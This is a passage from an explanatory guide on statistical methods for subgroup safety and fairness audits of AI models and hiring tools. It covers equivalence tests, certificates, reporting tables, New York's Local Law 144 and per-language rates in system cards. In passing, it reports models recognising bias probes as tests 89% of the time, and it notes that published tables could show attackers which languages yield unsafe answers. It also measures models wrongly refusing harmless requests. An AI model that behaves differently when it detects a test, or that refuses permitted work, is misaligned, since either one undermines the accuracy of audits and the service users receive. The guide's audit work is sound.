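With exact tests, the share under Bonferroni rises to nearly 40%. Almost all of these failures come from the 2-point gaps. If real users' prompts were spread over the cells the same way, a Bonferroni report would omit about 1,000 excess failures per million prompts. The auditor could not confidently identify any one of the missing cells, but could still warn readers that the unflagged cells, as a group, fail more often than the reference.

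### Testing whether a gap is small enough

An ordinary test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data contradict that assumption. A small sample rarely does, so a group can pass merely because the auditor collected little data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which examines claims that compressed models perform as well as the originals, observes that a non-significant result is often "just an absence of resolution".

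An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the gap is too large to accept. The auditor usually chooses a tolerance δ and runs two one-sided tests, one for whether the gap could be δ or more and one for whether it could be −δ or less. If the auditor can reject both possibilities at the 5% level, they conclude that the gap lies within the tolerance. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and δ. An auditor who worries only about extra failures needs just the first test, called a non-inferiority test.

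*Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) uses both kinds of test on the same data. Annotators compared 250 pairs of texts on a five-point scale where 3 meant equal quality. In ordinary tests, none of the eight measures differed significantly from 3 (the smallest p-value was 0.086). Rather than treat this as proof of equal quality, the researchers ran equivalence tests with a preset margin of 0.30, and all eight measures passed.

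Suppose a cell in the invented audit has 20 failures in 500 prompts. Its estimated gap is 1 point, which is too small to flag. The upper limit on the gap, 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, is 2.4 points. If the tolerance is 2 points, the auditor can't certify the cell either.

The auditor can still publish the 2.4, so that readers can apply their own tolerance. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of whether language models can report on their own computations, similarly reports the tightest margin its data support, because almost any trivial effect would be statistically significant with more than 11,000 paired trials.

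Two shortcuts can produce false certificates. One is to use the simple standard error when failures are few. That error is zero when there are no failures, so a cell with 20 clean prompts would pass any equivalence test. Exact binomial limits avoid this. The other is to skip the test and just compare the estimate with the tolerance. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this, deeming a model fair whenever the estimated disparity is inside the tolerance and unfair otherwise. If the tolerance were 2 points, a cell with a true gap of 3 points would pass about 20% of the time with 500 prompts and 42% of the time with 50.

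### Flags and certificates in the same audit

Cherian and Candès designed an audit that issues both flags and certificates, with a different error guarantee for each. Both rely on the bootstrap.

To flag groups, the auditor uses the redrawn samples to estimate each gap's standard error s*(G). The p-value for the hypothesis that group G is within the tolerance is

p(G) = 1 − Φ((ε̂(G) − δ)/s*(G))

where ε̂(G) is the estimated gap. The auditor then applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. This suits a search for problems, because the auditor expects most groups to be within the tolerance and wants a list that is mostly right.

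Certificates need an upper limit on every group's gap, and all the limits must hold at once. The auditor finds them much as in the bootstrap correction for flags, but records how far the gaps in each redrawn sample fell below their original estimates. The 95th percentile of the largest rescaled shortfalls, t*, gives the limit

ε_upper(G) = ε̂(G) + t* × ŝ(G)/P̂(G)²

where P̂(G) is the group's share of the data and ŝ(G) is the rescaling factor. For groups above a minimum size, the added margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval. Below that size it grows much faster. With the version Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a group that is already below the minimum makes its margin four times as wide.

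With simultaneous limits, the probability that at least one limit is too low is 5% in large samples. Under a 5% false discovery rate, an auditor who issued 60 certificates could expect up to three to be wrong, without knowing which ones. Simultaneous limits also let the auditor choose which groups to discuss after seeing the results, because the guarantee covers all of them.

The stricter standard makes groups hard to certify. In one simulation, the method certified 14.5% of the groups that met the tolerance when there were 100 observations in total, and 71% when there were 1,600. In another simulation, where qualifying groups only narrowly cleared the threshold, it never certified more than about 6% of them.

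Cherian and Candès's analysis of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, shows how much a verdict depends on the metric. Their flags concerned false positives, people labelled high-risk who did not reoffend, and fell mainly on the young. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, had defended it with a different metric, the share of people labelled high-risk who did reoffend. Among 2,525 defendants labelled high-risk, Cherian and Candès certified with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones.

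The company's narrower claim, that a high-risk label was no less accurate for Black defendants overall, therefore held up. But the same measure flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25, whose labels were right at least 5 points less often than average. Similarly, a safety auditor can certify that Hindi prompts draw no more unsafe answers than English ones even though the model wrongly refuses far more harmless requests in Hindi, so each certificate has to state which outcome it covers.

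### Two later methods

Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, replaced the bootstrap with a faster calculation. Their method finds the most nearly equal weights on the observations that would make the gaps match a hypothesised value. The more uneven the weights have to be, the less plausible the value. In simulations with 8,000 observations, the method's 95% confidence regions contained the true gaps 94 to 95% of the time, compared with 90 to 93% for the bootstrap. A simplified version took seconds, while the bootstrap took most of an hour.

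The "certificate of fairness" is a step backwards, however. The method issues it whenever the test fails to reject a gap of zero, so it means only that the group was not flagged. The certificate becomes easier to get as the sample shrinks, so a developer could improve its chances by testing less. Suppose a cell has a true failure rate of 8% against a known reference of 3%. Under an exact two-sided test at the 5% level, it would receive the certificate 63% of the time with 50 prompts and less than 1% of the time with 500.

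Three of the four researchers returned to the problem later in the year in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang and colleagues), which tests whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance instead of zero. On the COMPAS data, the test finds a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3. This "violation certification" is a strict form of flagging, so it does not show whether an unflagged group is within the tolerance.

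For early warnings, they offer more sensitive tests, which raise many more false alarms. They simulated audits in which 26 groups shared 1,000 observations. When every group was exactly at the tolerance, the strict test flagged at least one group in 5% of audits, and the most sensitive test did so in 90%. When every group exceeded the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the strict test caught 12% of the groups and the most sensitive test caught 46%.

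An auditor could probably get this sensitivity with fewer false alarms. By the paper's formula for large samples, the most sensitive test amounts to an ordinary one-sided test at the 8% level plus a 5% chance of an alarm unrelated to the gap, which comes from comparing two random halves of the same group. For a single group, an ordinary test at the 12.6% level would raise as many false alarms when the gap equals the tolerance, and would detect more real violations.

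Their COMPAS example also shows why uncertainty in the reference rate matters. They report a 90% lower bound of 2.51 points, compared with 1.87 in Cherian and Candès, and present it as a stronger certificate. But the method assumes that the error in the reference rate is negligible. In the counts published by ProPublica, the news organisation that compiled the data, 1,369 of 2,174 Black defendants labelled high-risk reoffended, as did 505 of 854 white defendants, a difference of 3.8 points. Treating the white rate as exact gives a standard error of 1.0 point and reproduces the 2.51 bound. Allowing for uncertainty in both rates doubles the standard error and lowers the bound to 1.3 points.

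The same shortcut would make both flags and certificates too easy to issue in any audit that uses a few hundred English prompts as its reference.

### The price of a certificate

Suppose the auditor in the invented audit sets a tolerance of 2 points. To certify a cell, the auditor must then reject a failure rate of 5% or more. With 500 prompts, a cell with a 5% failure rate averages 25 failures and has 16 or fewer in less than 5% of samples. If the auditor were testing only one cell, 16 or fewer failures would be enough to certify it. About two-thirds of the ordinary cells would meet that threshold.

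The auditor can allow at most 9 failures when certifying the cell alongside 111 others with a Bonferroni correction. An ordinary cell averages 15 failures and has 9 or fewer only about 7% of the time. For an ordinary cell with the average number of failures, the upper limit of the corrected confidence interval is 3% + 3.32 × 0.76% = 5.5%, which is above the 5% allowed.

By this normal approximation, about 800 prompts lower the limit to 5%. An exact test requires about 1,200, because counts vary more at a true rate of 5% than at 3%. Even then, only about half of the ordinary cells would be certified, because the others would have more failures than average by chance. Halving the tolerance to 1 point would roughly quadruple the number of prompts.

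The auditor can skip the correction if the only claim is that every cell is within the tolerance. If that claim is false, at least one cell exceeds the tolerance, and the auditor would certify that cell by mistake at most 5% of the time. But *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, notes that the chance of passing in every group falls as the number of groups grows. With 500 prompts per cell, a model with no gaps would have almost no chance of passing in all 112 cells. The auditor would need about 2,000 prompts per cell to give it a 90% chance.

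Certifying whole languages requires much less data. Each language has 8,000 prompts across the 16 topics, enough to show that a language with no gap is within about half a percentage point of the reference, even after correcting for seven languages. But a language can be certified even if its failure rate is much higher on one topic. If the failure rate for Hindi prompts about self-harm rose from 3% to 8%, the overall Hindi rate would rise by only 0.3 percentage points.

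Matching prompts across languages can also reduce the sample size needed for a certificate, for the same reason that it makes flags more precise. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* replaced the assumption that two models' answers are independent with the measured rate at which they differed, which changed the required sample size by a factor of 2.3 to 14.7. An auditor should therefore run a small pilot to estimate how often answers to matched prompts differ before choosing a sample size for certificates.

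### An audit that tested itself

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, show how to support a finding of no difference. They sent five models 40,726 requests to judge job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases that were identical except for the person's name. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases side by side. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 comparisons to test whether the same reversal occurred in these other settings, and none was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

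They then tested whether they could rule out gaps as large as those in the aid study, which were 0.090 points on the five-point rating scale and 0.067 places in the rankings. In hiring, applicants with Black names scored 0.047 points higher than those with white names, and the upper limit on this gap was 0.084, just inside the margin. The hiring rankings were much less precise, with a limit of 0.174 places. The researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications, which reduced the limit to 0.052. They disclose that they decided to collect more after seeing the first result.

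Results for the loan and medical rankings remained inconclusive. The smallest gaps the study could reliably detect were 0.132 places for loans and 0.232 for medical cases, two to three times the margin. A report that listed only flags would have shown nothing for these rankings or for the hiring rankings, even though the hiring data exclude a gap of the published size.

The loan ratings show that a gap can be real and still pass an equivalence test. Applicants with Black names scored 0.045 points higher, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.074. The interval excludes zero, at least before correction for multiple comparisons, but it also lies entirely below the equivalence margin of 0.090. Passing the test does not establish that a gap of this size is acceptable, because the margin came from an earlier result and not from a judgement about harm.

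The researchers also planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings to see whether their analysis would recover them. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48 and a gap of 0.25 as 0.19. For gaps of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but both intervals included zero. The analysis could therefore detect large disparities but not ones as small as those in dispute. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this and rely mainly on the equivalence tests.

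One format could not have detected any bias. When a model ranked four copies of the same application under different names, it tied them every time. It also tied them every time when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties are not evidence for or against racial bias. When asked what such a request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. More prompts in this format would have made the result look more certain but no more informative. The researchers instead had models rank applications of varying quality.

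A safety auditor can run a similar check by replacing 10 of the safe responses in a normal-looking cell of 500 with known unsafe ones, which creates a 2-point gap, and then repeating the usual grading and analysis. With exact tests, a Bonferroni audit flags a cell only if it has at least 30 failures, so it detects the planted gap only if the cell already had at least 20. At a true failure rate of 3%, that should happen in about 12% of repetitions. A much lower figure would suggest that the grader is missing unsafe answers, perhaps because it grades Kiswahili poorly. The check doesn't test how well the prompts provoke failures, which would require a version of the model with a known weakness in one language.

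### Flagged, certified or inconclusive

With both kinds of test in place, the auditor can give every cell one of three verdicts:

- **Flagged:** the cell passes the flagging rule in the written plan, such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%.
- **Certified:** the simultaneous upper limit on its gap is below the tolerance.
- **Inconclusive:** the data support neither verdict.

In a very large audit, a cell could qualify for both of the first two verdicts, as the loan ratings nearly did. If the auditor chose the tolerance carefully, the cell should count as certified, with its gap printed beside the verdict. The auditor could instead flag only gaps significantly larger than the tolerance, which removes the overlap but makes the audit much less sensitive. The audit would then almost never flag a cell whose true gap is exactly 2 points.

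The next table applies these verdicts to the invented audit, with exact tests and a 2-point tolerance. The counts are approximate averages.

| Prompts per cell | Flagged | Certified | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8 | 7 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 40 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 13 | 87 | 12 |

With 500 prompts per cell, a flag-only report would list 8 cells, and a reader might assume that the other 104 were fine. The audit has shown this for only 7 of them, and the other 97 are inconclusive. Four or five of those 97 have a true gap of 2 points, but the data can't show which ones.

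An auditor who can't run 2,000 prompts in every cell can spend the remaining budget on the inconclusive cells with the highest upper limits, or on the topics where a failure would do the most harm. The plan should fix the number of extra prompts, because an auditor who keeps adding prompts until a cell passes will eventually certify some cells by luck. Small groups, which some audit laws allow auditors to leave out, will often still be inconclusive. A dialect with only 50 usable prompts could not be certified in this audit, because even with no failures the simultaneous upper limit on its failure rate would be about 14%.

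## Writing a report that shows more than the flags

An auditor who has classified every cell as flagged, certified or inconclusive already has nearly everything a full report needs. The software that found the flags also computed results for the other cells, so publishing those results takes little extra work.

### What goes in the report

The report should open with the facts that apply to the whole audit. For the invented audit, the opening could read:

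> We compared the failure rates of 112 cells (7 languages by 16 topics) to a reference rate of 3%. We flagged 8 cells using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at 10%, so on average at most one flag in ten should be false. We certified 7 cells as less than 2 points above the reference. The other 97 are inconclusive because we can neither flag them nor rule out a gap of 2 points.

After this come the date of the written plan, any departures from it, and who or what graded the responses. Then comes a table with one row per cell. Six of the 112 rows might look like this, if the auditor had to throw out 450 badly translated prompts in the last one:

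| Cell | Prompts | Failures | Rate | 95% interval | Upper limit, all cells at once | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili, violent crime | 500 | 41 | 8.2% | 6.1% to 10.9% | 13.0% | Flagged |
| Hindi, self-harm | 500 | 26 | 5.2% | 3.6% to 7.5% | 9.3% | Flagged |
| Korean, self-harm | 500 | 25 | 5.0% | 3.4% to 7.3% | 9.1% | Inconclusive |
| Japanese, privacy | 500 | 15 | 3.0% | 1.8% to 4.9% | 6.4% | Inconclusive |
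| English, weapons | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 0.8% to 3.1% | 4.4% | Certified |
| Kiswahili, privacy | 50 | 2 | 4.0% | 1.1% to 13.5% | 22.0% | Inconclusive |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better than the standard one when failures are few. The flag-only version of the same six rows is much shorter:

| Cell | Rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Kiswahili, violent crime | 8.2% | 5.2 points |
| Hindi, self-harm | 5.2% | 2.2 points |

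A reader of the short table would probably draw two conclusions that the full table doesn't support: that the model handles self-harm badly in Hindi but not in Korean, and that its trouble in Kiswahili is confined to violent crime. The Hindi and Korean cells differ by one failure in 500, and the Korean cell was not flagged because its p-value was 0.010 and the cutoff was 0.007. The auditor has too little data on privacy prompts in Kiswahili to say much about them. The short table also omits the favorable finding that the English weapons cell is within the tolerance.

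The Japanese row is labeled "inconclusive" because its upper limit, adjusted for all 112 cells, is 6.4%, above the 5% that the tolerance allows. The table needs the column of upper limits because the row's 95% interval, which considers this cell alone, ends at 4.9% and makes the label look like a mistake. The column also lets a reader who would accept a gap of 4 points see that this cell qualifies.

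For each flagged row, the report should also show the retest result, in a separate column from the original rate. Wrongful refusals should have their own table, and if the auditor tested them for gaps too, the number of comparisons given in the opening paragraph should include those tests.

The auditor should publish the table as a data file as well as in the document. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected published bias audits of hiring software. Most of the tables were in formats that a computer could not read directly, so they had to write custom extraction code and copy some tables by hand.

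### Forest plots

A forest plot shows the same estimates and intervals graphically. Each row is a subgroup, with a mark for the estimate and a horizontal line for the interval. A vertical line marks the reference rate.

```
Kiswahili, violent crime              |           ---------o-----------
Hindi, self-harm                      | -------o---------
Korean, self-harm                     | ------o---------
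Japanese, privacy                -----o--------
English, weapons             ---o-----|
Kiswahili, privacy            --------|---o--------------------------------------
                          0%          3%                          10%
```

The near-identical Hindi and Korean results are easy to see here, as is the lack of data on privacy prompts in Kiswahili. For 112 cells, the auditor could draw one plot per topic, each showing seven languages.

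Forest plots are standard in clinical trial reports. Each row shows the treatment's effect in one group of patients, such as women or people over 65. Under the CONSORT guidelines, which many medical journals apply to trial reports, authors should report their subgroup analyses and say which were planned and which were exploratory. If authors could choose which planned subgroups to show, they would tend to show the striking ones, such as Gemini and Libra in the heart-attack trial ISIS-2. In a plot of all 12 star signs, those two would have looked like the worst results in a random spread. Complete results also let later researchers combine results for the same subgroup across several trials without the winner's curse inflating the estimate.

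People can still misread the plots. Many check only whether each interval crosses the reference, which turns the plot back into a list of flags. Others assume that two cells with overlapping intervals don't differ. A cell with 15 failures in 500 and another with 29 in 500 have overlapping intervals, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.03.

### The case for showing only the flags

Someone deciding whether to release a model in seven languages may spend only ten minutes on the audit, and a 112-row table gives the worst cell no more space than any of the 97 inconclusive ones. A developer can even use a long table to hide a bad result, since few people will reach row 87. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, had a milder form of this problem when they summarised the published evaluations of the open model OLMo 2. Its developers had disclosed more than most,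 but the results were scattered over so many tables that compiling an overview took a long time.

This is a good argument for putting the flags on the first page, but it doesn't justify leaving out the appendix. A reader with ten minutes can ignore the appendix, while another auditor, or a company planning to use the model in Korea, can look up the rows they need.

The objection about noise is harder to answer. Suppose the true failure rate is 3% in all 112 cells. The worst cell will still show about 5.1% on average, and a journalist who sorts the table could report that the chatbot is 70% more likely to give unsafe answers to Korean speakers. The developer might then make the model needlessly cautious in Korean. A flag-only report with a proper correction for multiple comparisons would usually have flagged no cells.

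The auditor can make this mistake less likely by sorting the rows by language and topic instead of by failure rate, printing shrunken estimates beside the raw ones, and stating above the table that the worst of 112 identical cells would be expected to show a failure rate of about 5.1%. Some people will misuse the table anyway. The auditor has to weigh that harm against the benefit of showing real gaps that the flags miss, such as the four or five among the invented audit's inconclusive cells.

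Privacy is a concern when the data come from real people, though not when auditors write all the prompts themselves. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets out how to audit hiring software, includes a made-up example with only four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, three of whom scored above the median. Anyone who knew those four applicants could make a good guess about each one's score.

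An auditor can withhold the figures for such a group but should keep its row, marked "withheld: fewer than 10 people", so that readers don't mistake its absence for a clean result. Withholding one row may not be enough. In another of the city's examples, 18 of 41 Native American or Alaska Native applicants advanced, including 11 of the 24 men. Even if the women's row is blank, a reader can subtract to find that 7 of the 17 women advanced. The auditor would have to withhold the men's row too, or merge the group with another.

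Finally, a detailed table could help attackers. If it shows that prompts about weapons get unsafe answers most often in Kiswahili, people who want those answers will translate their requests. They could find this out by trying a few languages, but a table based on 56,000 graded responses would save them time and might reveal weaknesses they would have missed.

However, a flag-only report gives attackers the part of the table they want. If secrecy is the aim, the flagged cells on dangerous topics are the ones to withhold, at least until the developer has fixed the problems. The auditor could publish results by language with those topics merged, and give the complete table to regulators and outside auditors. Similarly, developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send detailed model reports to the EU's AI Office, and any summary they publish can leave out details that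 would weaken their safeguards. The public has to trust whoever holds the full table, so the published version should name the holders and state how many cells it omits.

### What reporting standards ask for

Proposals for standard evaluation reports mostly deal with more basic omissions. Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers on evaluation reporting and designed a short card that lists a model's benchmarks, scores, metrics and prompting methods. The card also lists the languages tested, which is useful because developers often mention only the languages a model was trained on. The Qwen3 announcement, for instance, gave 119 training languages but didn't clearly identify which ones the developer had tested. Dhar and colleagues checked the benchmarks behind the scores and counted 63 tested languages.

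The card has no field for results by language or for confidence intervals, so a developer could complete it with a list of 63 languages and one score. Dhar and colleagues object to this kind of averaging elsewhere, because OLMo 2's developers had reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which made it impossible to tell how the model handled toxicity or bias. But the card Dhar and colleagues made for OLMo 2 has only one safety row, with that same average, 80.6.

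*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has a better structure for subgroup results. It places every score in a five-level hierarchy: a family of benchmarks, a composite index, a single benchmark, a split within it, and a metric. A split might be the algebra questions in a mathematics test, and Hindi prompts about self-harm could also be one. Readers can start with the summary and work down to the details, and there are separate views for researchers and policy readers. This solves much of the problem of limited attention.

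The system collects results that others have published, though, so it can't break down a pooled rate if the developer never released the separate results behind it. Reuel and colleagues applied it to about 100,000 results from 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold about half the time. A confidence interval doesn't cover differences in how organisations run a test, so an auditor also has to describe the set-up in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

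Model cards, the documents that usually accompany openly released models, contain even less. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. All but two had a card, and 376 had fields about safety. Only 183 cards contained a keyword related to harmful bias or to homogenisation, and a general warning that the model may be biased was enough to count. The safety sections often contained a warning that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any test or observed failure. More popular models were no more likely to have thorough documentation, so demand from users doesn't seem to be improving the cards. Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that would include practical safety evaluations.

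Official guidance is also general. NIST, the US standards agency, tells organisations in its risk management framework to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but neither that framework nor the EU code sets out a table of subgroup results. The best example of a rule that specifies the rows and columns is a city law about hiring.

### New York's Local Law 144

Local Law 144 prohibits employers in New York City from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate for the most-selected group, which gives the "impact ratio". If the tool scores candidates, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor must calculate the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

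The employer then has to publish the number of applicants, the rate and the ratio for every category, whether or not a gap looks worrying. The law has no flagging rule. According to NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), this law does not require the employer to act on a bad result, though laws against discrimination still apply. The city has also not set a specific requirement for statistical significance.

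These are three of the 14 combined categories in the example the city provides:

| Category | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

A report that showed only ratios below 0.8 would list only the 17 Native American women. But if the tool had selected one more of them, their ratio would have been 0.90, and the 95% interval for their selection rate runs from 22% to 64%. The evidence of a disparity is stronger for the Black men, whose gap with the white men has a p-value of 0.014 before any correction. At the white men's rate, about 23 more Black men would have advanced, compared with two more Native American women. Readers can make these comparisons only because the law requires the whole table.

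*The Rules of the City of New York* lets an auditor exclude a category from the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but the published summary must still give the category's number of applicants, its selection or scoring rate, and the reason for the exclusion. The 17 women are 0.7% of the 2,571 applicants in the example, so an auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8, though readers could still calculate it by dividing 41.2 by 52.2. This is a sensible way to treat small groups in a safety audit too, because it keeps the data visible but avoids drawing attention to an unreliable ratio.

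Many published audits have been hard to find or incomplete. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits from the law's first 16 months, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many applicants' race or sex was missing from the data, and they showed that including these applicants could often have changed whether a tool met the four-fifths rule. Some employers or auditors posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

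Enforcement has also been weak, which suggests that a rule requiring complete tables needs someone to check them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a review of the city's enforcement by the New York State Comptroller. The city had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

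### A hiring tool that passes when its results are pooled

A table can include every racial group and still hide large gaps if each row combines too many different decisions. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this in about 4.2 million job applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The data came from pymetrics, a company whose software recommends or rejects applicants based on how they play a set of online games.

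The pooled results looked acceptable. The software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published a pooled analysis with a similar result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, because US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 136 met both conditions, and about 82 still did after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Those 82 positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. (Some summaries, including Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), give this as 26% of Black applicants. The paper's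 figure for applicants is 31%.)

Pooling can hide gaps in two ways. One is that gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Stanford HAI gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

| Position | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Black rate ÷ white rate |
|---|---|---|---|
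| Warehouse | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 1.2 |
| Finance | 150 of 500 (30%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.6 |
| Both | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 750 of 1,500 (50%) | 1.0 |

Bana told Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, that the researchers found roughly this pattern.

The other way is dilution, which needs no gaps in the opposite direction. In the affected positions, 11,513 more Black applications would have succeeded if Black applicants had been selected at the rate of the most-selected group. That is 29% of the Black applications to those positions but only 7.4% of the roughly 155,000 Black applications overall. If the software had recommended Black applicants at the white rate of 58.3% everywhere else, the shortfall would have lowered their overall rate to about 50.9%. The ratio would then be 0.87, which still passes, so dilution alone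 was enough to hide the problem. The actual rate was slightly higher, at 52.5%, perhaps because gaps in other positions partly offset the shortfall or because Black applicants applied more often for jobs with high recommendation rates.

The figure of 11,513 is probably somewhat too high for the positions it covers, since the researchers selected positions with large gaps and measured those gaps against each position's best-performing group. But about 60% of applicants had not stated their race, and many positions had too little data to test, so the study probably missed other affected positions. The researchers also don't yet know why the tools are biased (Stanford University, 2026).

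Correcting for multiple comparisons reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact on Hispanic applicants from 46 to about 6, but most of the positions flagged for Black applicants remained. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the uncorrected results may matter just as much in law, because a regulator can investigate a single employer.

New York's rules allow the kind of pooling that hid these gaps. Several employers can combine their data in one audit, even if they are hiring for different types of positions. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position instead. Even combining positions by occupation hid most of the gaps.

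A safety audit would hide gaps in the same way if its table had one row per language, averaged over all topics. The rows should therefore be as narrow as the situations in which users could be harmed. Narrow rows contain less data, so more of them will be inconclusive. In the hiring study, only 772 of the 1,746 positions had enough data to test for a gap affecting Black applicants. A list of the 82 flagged positions would not show that most positions went untested. An auditor can publish the narrow rows alongside the more precise totals for each language and topic, and state how many rows had too little data to judge.

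## Reading the subgroup results that frontier developers publish

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document that describes its tests and their results. System cards give pooled rates, some margins of error and a few sentences about where the model did well or badly, but rarely a table with one row per cell. Readers therefore have to work out what the figures imply for a particular subgroup, such as Arabic speakers.

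Anthropic's 2026 cards are useful examples because two early ones break down test results by language, while a later one reports the same kind of test without that breakdown.

### Seven language rates, then one pooled rate

The test measures how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic runs it in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, reports both rates pooled over the seven languages, with margins of error, and for each language, without margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, reports them the same way.

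By September the language tables had gone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, as mentioned earlier, pools its results over the same seven languages and 16 policy areas. Anthropic gives no reason for the change in that part of the card. It still ran the prompts in every language, so it presumably has the separate rates. The card does have a section on multilingual performance, but that covers capability benchmarks, not safety. (Fable 5.1 is no longer the newest version: Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor on 9 November.)

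### Working the Opus 4.6 table

The failure rates below come from the Opus 4.6 card, with harmless-response rates converted to unsafe-response rates. The margins are estimates, explained after the table.

| Language | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Wrongful refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% ± 0.24 | 0.37% ± 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.39% ± 0.16 | 0.35% ± 0.15 |
| Chinese | 0.36% ± 0.15 | 0.56% ± 0.19 |
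| French | 0.28% ± 0.13 | 0.54% ± 0.19 |
| Korean | 0.28% ± 0.13 | 0.82% ± 0.23 |
| Hindi | 0.22% ± 0.12 | 1.06% ± 0.26 |
| Arabic | 0.13% ± 0.09 | 1.09% ± 0.26 |
| Pooled, as published | 0.36% ± 0.05 | 0.68% ± 0.07 |

To put a margin on each language, a reader needs the number of responses per language, which the card doesn't state. The pooled margin gives a first estimate. If m is an ordinary 95% margin on a rate p, the number of responses is

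N = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

For wrongful refusals, p is 0.0068 and m is 0.0007, so N is about 53,000, or 7,600 per language.

The size of the prompt set suggests a smaller number. Anthropic says the test uses 6,000 handwritten prompts. If half of them are harmless, and the model answered each one in seven languages, both with and without extended thinking (a mode in which it reasons at length before answering), that makes 42,000 responses, or 6,000 per language. Rounding of the published margin can't explain the difference. But the card's margins also look slightly too narrow on a second test, whose size is known. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused 8.50% of harmless requests on that test, with a published margin of 0.13 points, while the usual formula for 140,000 responses gives 0.15. The margins in the table therefore assume 6,000 responses per language, the more cautious figure. They also assume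 that each language has the same number of responses, which is consistent with the card because a plain average of the seven rates matches both pooled rates.

Seven languages make 21 pairs, so a Bonferroni correction at 5% lowers the p-value cutoff for each pair to 0.0024. The wrongful refusal rate is 0.72 percentage points higher in Arabic than in English, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.02 and a p-value of about 0.000004. Ten of the 21 pairs have p-values below the cutoff. Arabic and Hindi each have higher rates than English, Russian, French and Chinese, though the difference between Hindi and Chinese only just meets the cutoff. Korean has a higher rate than English and Russian.

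This nearly matches what Anthropic reports in the card, which is that refusal rates are higher in Arabic, Hindi and Korean than in the other four languages. That claim covers twelve pairs of languages, and only Korean against French and Korean against Chinese fail the test.

The calculation treats all 6,000 responses as independent, but they aren't, because the model answered each prompt in two modes. In the worst case, the two answers always agree, and there are effectively only 3,000 observations per language. Four pairs would still pass: Arabic and Hindi, each compared with English and Russian. All seven languages seem to share one set of prompts, so a prompt-by-prompt comparison might be more precise, but only Anthropic has the data to run it.

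For unsafe responses the pattern is reversed, with English having a higher rate than each of the other six languages. All six gaps remain significant after the correction (four of them in the worst case), and no gap between any other pair of languages does. Anthropic describes the differences between languages here as "minimal", which is fair in percentage points, since the largest is 0.76. But the higher rate in that pair is almost seven times the lower one, which would matter on topics where any failure is grave.

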